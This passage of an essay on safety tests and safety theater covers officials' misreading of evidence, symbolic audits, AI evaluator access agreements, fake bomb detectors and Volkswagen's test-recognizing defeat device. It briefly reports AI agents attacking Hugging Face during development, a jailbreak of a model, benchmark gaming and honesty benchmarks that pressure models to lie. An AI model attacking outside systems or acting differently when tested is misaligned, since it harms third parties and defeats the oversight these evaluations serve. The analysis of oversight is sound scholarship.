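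MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, drew this as a curve of uncertainty that starts high, drops and rises again, with users at the lowest point. He sketched the curve to illustrate a pattern he saw in several pieces of research, and it has no measured points.

The history of AI detectors fits the curve quite well. Turnitin warned against relying on its detector alone, some universities relied on it alone anyway, and outside critics called such tools dangerous. A quote from the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* illustrates the insiders' side of the curve: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them."

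The best objection also comes from climate science. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found that it was hard to separate a model's makers from its users, and that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to see what was wrong with their own models. AI companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI built the environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and didn't know about the attack while it was happening. An official who wants to know a test's weaknesses should therefore ask both its makers and somebody who has tried to use the results and been disappointed.

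### Why a number is easier to defend

Officials may prefer a number even when they know its flaws. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials usually adopt strict quantification because their position is weak. They can rely on their own judgment if outsiders trust them, but when outsiders are hostile, officials need a procedure that appears to leave no room for judgment, so that nobody can accuse them of favoritism.

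His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses. From 1936, American law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies challenged the Corps' figures, and over the following decades its calculations became more uniform and elaborate. French state engineers had calculated costs and benefits since the 19th century, but they belonged to a secure elite and could rely much more on their own judgment.

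Porter's evidence is a few detailed histories. The French and American engineers differed in many ways besides the pressure they faced, and archives seldom reveal what an official privately believed about a number. Still, his account explains why officials would rely on a number they know is crude, which ignorance doesn't explain. A regulator can defend even a crude threshold of 10^25 operations against a company's lawyers far more easily than a judgment that a model seems dangerous. Fixed rules also do some good, because they make it harder for officials to favor their friends.

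People who write to officials face similar pressure. The Strategy Unit, an analysis team in England's National Health Service, describes business cases in which "serious admissions of uncertainty are rare" because the process rewards confidence. This is an insider's opinion, but few applicants for public money would dispute it.

### Experiments on officials

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, directly tested what officials do when the uncertainty does reach them, which none of the evidence above shows. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

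Participants imagined a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school and assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program, such as cash payments to families. They then saw two hypothetical study results. These were randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected and to have narrow, wide or no confidence intervals. Participants then assigned probabilities again.

Decision makers' responses to a new result can be compared with the correct response. In the simplest case, a decision maker should give the result a weight of A / (A + B), where A is the variance of her existing belief and B is the variance of the result. Suppose she expects a gain of 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If A and B are equal, the weight is 1/2 and she should now expect 3. If the study's confidence interval is twice as wide, B is four times as large, so the weight drops to 1/5 and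 she should expect only 2.4. Someone who neglects the uncertainty changes her estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

Vivalt and Coville found signs of two biases. People gave new results about 0.17 more weight after good news than after bad. They also adjusted too little for the width of the interval, but this result was noisy and statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The effect of good news is also somewhat uncertain. Only 55% of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1, as any sensible mixture of old belief and new evidence would, and among those answers the effect fell to about 0.08 and was no longer significant.

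The researchers simulated a typical participant reading six studies to see what the biases might add up to. She would expect a gain of 4.5 points, where an unbiased reader would expect 4.1, and her 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The excess confidence is considerably larger than the excess optimism and is probably more worrying for safety decisions.

Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite being less familiar with the programs. But the two groups did not differ significantly in bias, though the study included so few policymakers that it could have missed a difference. If the finding holds, experts are about as prone as officials to neglect the uncertainty in a result, and handing decisions to experts would not solve this part of the problem.

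A follow-up with 877 online workers showed the neglect of precision more clearly, although the workers weren't officials. They bid tokens for information that would help them win a bonus. On average, they bid 22 tokens for the most precise result on offer and 17 for the least precise. Given their stated beliefs, those results were worth about 40 and 5 tokens to them, respectively.

Other results are more favorable to officials. In another part of the main experiment, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. They responded to the uncertainty in the right direction, but not enough. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that participants would have given 14.5 points less to cash transfers if they had read the intervals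 correctly. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found that Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies and valued larger studies more.

Judges have had trouble with base rates. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a set of problems for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). In one, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures someone. Workers secure barrels negligently one time in 1,000. A negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1% chance. The probability of negligence is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges who answered chose the correct range of 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%. The question included the base rate, so better summaries would not have helped the judges who got it wrong. An official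 who hears that a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones has to solve the same kind of problem, usually without being told the base rate.

None of these experiments used AI safety results, and it seems nobody has run one that did. Stanford HAI asserts that the gap between what companies test and what they claim is "driving misguided policy decisions", but its brief doesn't give an example of an official misreading a score. *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* (Turobov, 2025) argues that high benchmark scores lead policymakers to think AI is ready for sensitive political work. Its evidence is one model's poor answer to a question about compensation policy, which doesn't show how policymakers interpret scores.

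### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence or weighing it properly. In one experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students working without one. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

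Legislators and other rule writers may also defer to machines, but the experiments on operators don't establish that they do. The students had to watch several things at once and react quickly, so it made sense to rely on the aid for some of this. A legislator has months to decide, and opponents who are eager to point out what she has missed. But she has nothing like the gauges, which would have let the students catch each error by looking. If she reads that a classifier is 99.9% precise, she can't check the figure herself and may never learn that it was wrong.

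Lawmakers and university managers who know that a tool makes errors often require a human to review its output. The EU's proposal on child abuse material relied partly on staff to check flags, and many universities tell lecturers to use their own judgment alongside a detector score. But reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will probably agree with it too often. Rule makers can therefore understand a detector's error rate and still overrate the system, because they overestimate how many errors reviewers will catch.

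### Misunderstanding or lack of a better option

Officials may see that a signal is weak and act on it anyway because they lack the time, staff or political support for anything better. The explanations so far assume instead that they give it too much weight because something distorts their view of it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Using Science to Address Inaction, Not Just Uncertainty*, a former US fisheries regulator recalls that his decisions were mostly about the consequences of acting or failing to act. He doubts that training policymakers in scientific caveats helps.

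A weak signal can justify a strong response. Suppose that halting a model unnecessarily would do a tenth as much harm as the model might, and that a halt would prevent the model's harm. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. An official who wrongly believes that a warning is 90% reliable will order a halt, and so will one who correctly believes that it is 20% reliable, so the decision doesn't show which of them understood the test.

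An experiment could distinguish these explanations using a case where a correct reading of the technical result favors getting a second test before deciding. Researchers would explain the result's limits to some officials, chosen at random, and offer some the money and time for a second test.

| | If officials misunderstand the signal | If officials lack a better option |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the limits | Changes what they ask for | Changes little |
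| Offering a second test | Changes little, since they see no need for it | Most accept |

The existing experiments offer weak and mixed evidence. Vivalt and Coville's participants put more money into further research when the evidence was imprecise, which is what people who understand uncertainty would do if they had a way to reduce it. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters improve tax collection, and this raised the share of municipalities using such letters by 10 percentage points. Some of the other municipalities may already have been sending letters, but many presumably faced obstacles that information didn't remove, even for such an inexpensive policy.

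Public records can help too. The sponsors of SB 53 dropped audits from the bill to meet opponents' objections, so California's legislators clearly faced constraints. Australian Catholic University's slowness to drop its detector is harder to explain, because people at an institution can know something that the decision maker does not. Whoever designed the European Commission's 99.9% infographic may never have seen the warning from Parliament's researchers. Uncertainty absorption can therefore look like bad faith from outside. To settle such a case, an investigator would need the briefing that the decision maker received.

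A shortage of time or staff can explain why an official acts on a weak signal, but not why she describes it wrongly. The University of Melbourne gained nothing by telling students that its detector was "98% confident", and an accurate sentence would have taken no more time or staff. Failures of the claim test therefore point to misunderstanding, or to somebody with a reason to exaggerate. Such shortages can more often explain decisions that rest on a signal alone. In those cases, an official who already knows the caveats needs a second source of evidence more than another warning.

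## Safety theater and who benefits from it

A weak test can suit the people who order it, run it and cite it, even when they all understand its limits. In his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, the security expert Bruce Schneier used the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. Safety theater, the AI equivalent, makes people feel or look protected but changes the risk little.

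Safety theater, unlike fraud, doesn't require anyone to deceive others knowingly. A company that announces a thousand hours of red teaming may have done every hour of it, and its staff may sincerely believe that the work made the model safe. Feffer and colleagues had such cases in mind when they warned that red teaming can verge on security theater. Some conduct falls between sincere theater and fraud. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reports that Meta may have gamed a benchmark by submitting a specially tuned version of its model instead of the one it released. Meta's announcement mentioned the tuning in small print, so it was true but misled readers who missed that note.

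Partial protection reduces risk, but a measure that partly protects against one threat can be theater against another. A text watermark helps identify some of the AI-generated text that careless users paste unchanged. It does almost nothing against a propaganda office that runs a model without a watermark, so a minister who presented it as a defense against foreign propaganda would be engaging in theater.

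### Audits as ritual, compliance as symbol

Research on auditing explains how honest people can end up producing safety theater. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management partly because governments wanted to control organizations from a distance. Auditors can't watch every surgery or lecture, so they check the organization's own controls, such as whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing its treatments and keeps records of the reviews. Organizations then get better at keeping records, and the audit reassures people whether or not the service has improved. When a scandal shows that an audit missed something, the usual response is more auditing.

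Power drew on official documents and other people's case studies and did not measure quality before and after audits. He explains how an audit can become a ritual but not how often this happens. His account applies closely to Illinois's SB 315, because auditors under that law will check whether a company followed its own framework.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, uses a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they set up antidiscrimination offices and written rules. Those most exposed to government scrutiny tended to act first. The new offices let employers show commitment to the law whether or not hiring changed.

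*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated the existence of these offices and rules as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether these measures worked. Employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. Most disputes never reach a written opinion, and the sample is weak evidence about those.

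Structures that begin as symbols can still do some good. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and found that those that made a particular person or committee responsible for diversity later had more diverse managers, while diversity training had little effect. An AI company's safety framework could also do some good or remain a symbol, and it seems more likely to do good if a named person has to act on it. No court seems to have accepted such a framework as proof of reasonable care yet, but Edelman's work suggests that some judges eventually will.

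### Why a firm might prefer a weak test

Suppose a firm has to choose between a weak test that costs 1 and a rigorous test that costs 10. (The numbers are only an illustration.) With the weak test, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes it as inadequate. With the rigorous test, there is a 20% chance of a bad result. Either event costs the firm 100, through penalties in the first case and through delays, repairs and lost sales in the second. The firm prefers the weak test when

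cost of weak test + (chance of exposure × penalty) < cost of rigorous test + (chance of bad result × loss)

The left side is 1 + 5 = 6 and the right side is 10 + 20 = 30, so the firm chooses the weak test.

| Change | Weak test | Rigorous test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 30 | Weak |
| The rigorous test is free | 6 | 20 | Weak |
| A bad result costs the firm nothing | 6 | 10 | Weak |
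| The chance of exposure rises to 30% | 31 | 30 | Rigorous |
| The penalty for exposure rises to 600 | 31 | 30 | Rigorous |
| The chance of exposure rises to 20%, and a bad result costs 50 | 21 | 20 | Rigorous |

Subsidizing good tests and forgiving bad results would together reverse the choice, but neither would do so alone. Raising the chance of exposure would reverse it only if the chance exceeded 29%, and raising the penalty would do so only if the penalty exceeded 580.

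Reaching 29% by waiting for accidents is hard. If only a flawed model can expose a weak test, and the rigorous test would catch every flawed model, at most 20% of weak tests will be discovered. Even in that extreme case, the penalty would have to exceed 145. Regulators who want rigorous tests therefore probably need someone to inspect the tests directly.

The illustration leaves out what a firm gains from a rigorous test. The test may find a fault before customers do, and a credible pass may attract buyers. If those benefits are worth more than 24, the firm will choose the rigorous test even without regulation. This is probably common for faults that annoy paying customers and less common for harms that fall on other people.

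### Evaluators, regulators and politicians

Developers don't always want a clean result either. Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, points out that an alarming finding about a model's capabilities also advertises them. Hiscott mentions a more cynical reading, in which companies stress the risks so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Neither shows that any company acted for these reasons.

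Evaluators face pressure from both AI companies and the media. They need a company's permission to do their work, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that they often get limited access, information and time. An evaluator who hopes for better terms has a reason to be tactful. But according to Leicht, the press and social media reward frightening results, and a model that does something alarming 1% of the time makes nearly as good a headline as one that does it half the time.

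Donors who fund evaluators often also fund the policy groups that want evaluations made compulsory, and Leicht regards this overlap as an obvious target for opponents. He recalls that Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while involved with a company that sold evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to bill the companies it tests, but it still has a stake in whether testing stays central to policy.

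A regulator who receives a good report can show that she was diligent. After a bad report she has to act, perhaps without the staff or legal power to do so, so she has little reason to ask for a harder test. Politicians get credit when they announce a testing requirement, while any failure is likely to surface years later, when somebody else is in office. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. These incentives make theater likely, but they don't prove that a particular official wanted it, because ordinary misreadings of technical results produce much of the same behavior.

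### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied a form of theater in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. They combined dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking on that measure.

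Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A developer could raise its score on either simply by training a more capable model. Jailbreak resistance correlated much less with capability, and more capable models tended to do worse on WMDP, which counts hazardous knowledge against a model.

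A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since users are better off with a model that repeats fewer myths, but a rising score on it is poor evidence that anyone worked on safety. The correlations describe 2024 models and could change once developers train for a particular test.

Later work suggests that better-designed tests can separate safety from ability. The MASK benchmark (2025), which has the same lead author, first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability has little to do with resistance to attack. An official who sees a better safety score can ask whether it would have risen anyway with a larger model.

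### Do evaluators help or hinder regulation?

Some of the people most worried about AI want less evaluation. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argued for this in a 2026 critique. According to Torchbearer Community's summary, even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and share staff and culture with them.

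Alfour's more fundamental objection is that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. If experts think a technology might kill everyone, he argues, its makers should have to show that it won't. Evaluations instead let companies continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. He also thinks evaluations draw money and talent away from campaigning for binding rules.

Defenders reply that binding rules now exist in the EU, California and New York, and that evaluators helped make them possible. Legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. They also argue that people who understand AI systems will often have worked at AI companies, just as financial regulators have often worked at banks. Critics, defenders say, should point to bad decisions instead of shared acquaintances.

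Alfour is right about current law, since a company in California can release a model without proving that it is safe. But legislators chose that rule, and evaluations don't require it. A law that required developers to prove safety would still need tests as evidence. His claim that no outside finding had ever constrained a model also no longer holds, because the US Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. The defenders' causal claim is just as hard to establish, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without evaluators.

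Leicht supports evaluations but worries about alarming results that have no consequences. If the results show that a model is seriously dangerous, its release is a scandal and the evaluators should say so loudly. If they only point to dangers in later models, the dramatic reporting is overblown and will damage evaluators' credibility. In both cases, people get used to seeing worrying results followed by a normal release. Opponents of regulation can later say that evaluators warned about o1 too and nothing happened.

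Leicht proposes that evaluators, or some neutral body, attach a recommendation to each result, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether the result concerns this model or the general trend. Readers could then check who had raised false alarms. But developers may not invite back an evaluator who recommends against a release. Leicht gives no data on whether people are becoming numb to warnings, and developers still react to some bad results. Anthropic restricted the first release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra.

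### The access agreements of October and November 2026

The agreements that followed the Hugging Face break-in were meant to make outside evaluators less dependent on what companies chose to show them. These evaluators had often tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. That seems right, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

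In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's conditions include editorial control for the evaluator, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings.

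Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive this access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The main terms appear in press reports on Anthropic, including EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026); in Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026); and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

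| Evaluator | Team and time | What it can publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Its risk assessments | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, with methods and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence; things employees said, unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently |
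| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A report under its own editorial control | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

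The rule on internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks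 it breaks the promise, and both judgments seem fair. Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

A report published on November 5 shows some of what deep access can achieve. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, unpaid except for free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

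METR's access still revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known. That report, published in August, described a large speed-up of the company's research from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could also read the private version, which put the central estimate just under a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording therefore claimed more certainty than Anthropic had, a mild failure of the claim test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Letting an outsider contradict the company in public provides partial protection, even with heavy redactions.

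Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard doesn't address the hope of future access, which can influence an evaluator without any payment.

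Nobody has shown that these ties changed a finding, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that they don't always. But readers couldn't tell if an evaluator had softened a sentence. Direct payment is a clearer conflict of interest, familiar from credit rating agencies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had also announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition about other business.

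Making evaluators more independent wouldn't give them a clear standard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify.

### What would happen if the result were bad?

Schneier himself defends some security theater. In his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, he describes the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abductions. He puts the risk of abduction at about one in 375,000 for American babies, so the bracelets could do little to make them safer. But they were cheap and calmed parents, whose fear far exceeded the risk. He accepts theater when it brings people's feelings closer to reality, but adds that politicians and companies more often use it to avoid the hard work of real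 security.

This defense rarely works for advanced AI, because it requires somebody to know the real risk. Hospitals had decades of records on abductions, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI-assisted biological attack. An official therefore can't tell whether a reassuring test corrects an exaggerated fear or creates false confidence. Reassuring parents also didn't change the risk to their babies, but a reassured legislature may drop a law that would have lowered the risk.

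A practical way to recognize safety theater is to ask who would have to act on a bad result, whether they could refuse, and who would find out. If a bad result would change nothing and no outsider would learn of it, the test protects no one, however rigorous it is. It may still be useful research, as long as nobody presents it as a safeguard.

New York City's hiring law attaches little consequence to a bad audit, because an employer can keep using the tool afterward. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring a bad result to appear in a published summary, although what happens next depends on the company's own framework. Test results had more effect in Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, where they changed who could use the model.

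The new access agreements fall in between. METR can publish an unfavorable conclusion about Anthropic, which puts the company under pressure, but the announced terms don't oblige Anthropic to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A regulator could change that by requiring companies to respond publicly to each adverse finding within a fixed time and state what they will do.

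A test can also have severe consequences and still be a bad basis for a decision, as when a university punishes a student based only on a detector score.

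## Earlier failures in other industries

Officials in other fields have also based serious decisions on bad tests, and some of those cases are old enough to show how that reliance ended. Soldiers in Iraq, Thailand and Mexico searched for bombs and drugs with devices that detected nothing. Volkswagen's diesel cars controlled their pollution properly only during the official test. Credit ratings contained real information, but regulators wrote them into financial rules while the bonds' sellers paid for the ratings. At Grenfell Tower in London, builders used cladding and insulation that had been fire-tested in different arrangements.

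### Bomb detectors that detected nothing

The ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a swiveling antenna and no battery. James McCormick, the British businessman who sold it, claimed that it ran on the user's static electricity and pointed toward explosives or drugs up to a kilometer away. Another British company, Global Technical, sold a very similar device, the GT200. Small movements of the user's wrist made the antennas swing, and people rarely notice themselves making such movements, so a soldier who suspected a car could see the antenna turn toward it without realizing their own wrist had moved it.

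Iraq was the main customer for the ADE 651. McCormick was convicted of fraud, and the judge, Hone (2013), put worldwide sales at over 7,000 devices in *R -v- James McCormick*, at prices from $2,500 to $30,000. Each cost less than $50 to make. Iraqi forces used the device at hundreds of checkpoints, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009).

*Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports that the Mexican government bought more than 940 GT200s, most of them for the army, at roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each. *Molecular detector (Non)Technology in Mexico* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) cites press investigations that counted more than 5,000 people detained with no evidence against them except a reading from such a device. In southern Thailand, civil rights lawyers estimated that GT200 readings had led to about 10%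 of arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010).

Evidence against the devices was available before most of these sales. In 2002, American government scientists ran a blind test of the MOLE, an earlier product from Global Technical. The MOLE found the explosives in 6 of 20 trials, when guessing would have found them in about 5, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Double-Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System*.

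A judge in a Mexican drug case ordered the army to take part in a test of the GT200. On October 21, 2011, the physicists Mochán and Ramírez-Solís met two army operators in an empty ballroom. The operators inspected the room and signed a statement that the device should work there. One operator then hid more than 1,600 stimulant capsules and four bullets in one of eight identical boxes, and the other used the device to search for them.

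In the first four rounds, the searcher watched the sample being hidden, and the GT200 pointed to the right box every time. Then the physicists made the test blind. They chose the box by tossing a coin three times, and the hiding team left the room before the searching team came in. Over 20 blind rounds, the GT200 pointed to the right box three times, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from guessing.

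The blinding had a flaw. The operators were getting tired, so they swapped roles every five rounds and learned the results so far. But knowing that earlier searches had failed couldn't help anyone find the next sample.

With only twenty rounds, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as high as 34%, so this test alone couldn't rule out a slight ability. The three blind tests together are more convincing.

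| Test | Device | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | MOLE | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| Thailand, 2010 | GT200 | 4 of 20 | 5 |
| Mexico, 2011 | GT200 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 13 of 60 | 12.5 |

People who opened the devices also found no working parts.

The four perfect rounds at the start help explain why people bought the GT200. Reyes-Galindo found that Mexican agencies often bought it after a demonstration by the seller, usually without running a formal test. A demonstration will nearly always succeed if the person holding the wand knows where the sample is.

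Exposure stopped the sale of the devices much sooner than their use. Britain banned exports to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, and in 2013 its courts sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and Gary Bolton of Global Technical to seven. In Thailand, the prime minister announced the bad result and said the government would buy no more, according to Reuters' *THAILAND*, but the armed forces said they would keep using the ones they had. Years later, the Thai army was still paying for checks on 757 of them, according to The Nation Thailand.

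Iraq took the longest to ban the fake bomb-detecting wands. The Jordan Times' *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (2016) reports that American and British commanders had told the government early on that the wands were useless, and that an official inquiry in 2010 was inconclusive. The prime minister banned them only in July 2016, after a bomb killed almost 300 people in Baghdad. The minibus carrying the bomb had probably passed at least half a dozen checkpoints. Nearly two weeks later, soldiers at some checkpoints were still using the wands.

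Mexican prosecutors appealed the exclusion of GT200 evidence, and the Supreme Court took up the question. The defense ministry then refused to supply devices for testing, the prosecutors dropped the appeal, and the court set no general precedent. Reyes-Galindo reports that the court later limited only the use of readings to justify home searches.

All three governments fail the known-limits test. The sole-basis test applies most clearly to the Mexican detentions. In Iraq, Hone accepted that checkpoints also used other means of detection, which is partly why nobody could prove that the wand had caused a particular death. Some buyers may not have misread the evidence. An Iraqi court convicted the head of the interior ministry's bomb squad of taking a bribe from the manufacturer, and a better explanation of blind trials would have made no difference to him.

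### The car that recognized its test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. To certify a car, regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then.

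Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap without looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the results in grams of NOx per kilometer, for which the legal limit was 0.043.

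| Car | Laboratory | Highway | Los Angeles streets | Rural hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| C (another maker) | Not measured | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Car A emitted 28 to 68 times as much on these routes as in the laboratory. If anything, the laboratory figure should have been higher, because that test included a cold start, when pollution controls work poorly. Car C stayed close to the limit except in the hills, so ordinary driving didn't by itself explain the high readings.

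Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone, and they warned against generalizing from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The researchers suggested innocent explanations for car B's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small. They also took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended. This was reasonable, and in a sense true, but it shows that a corrupted test can mislead even the researchers about to expose it.

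California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It recalled cars in December 2014, but the board's retests still found high emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until the company explained the high emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

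American regulators do well on the known-limits test. They formally accused the company 16 months after the road results were published. That was fast for a regulator facing a large company with a plausible excuse, though still a long time for people to be breathing the fumes.

In 2011 the European Commission's own research center found that diesel cars' average emissions on the road were two to four times the limits. The Commission did not question how member states were enforcing the rules, according to a parliamentary text published by the Greens/EFA group. However, the European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission had started to develop a road test before the Volkswagen scandal, which sped up that work.

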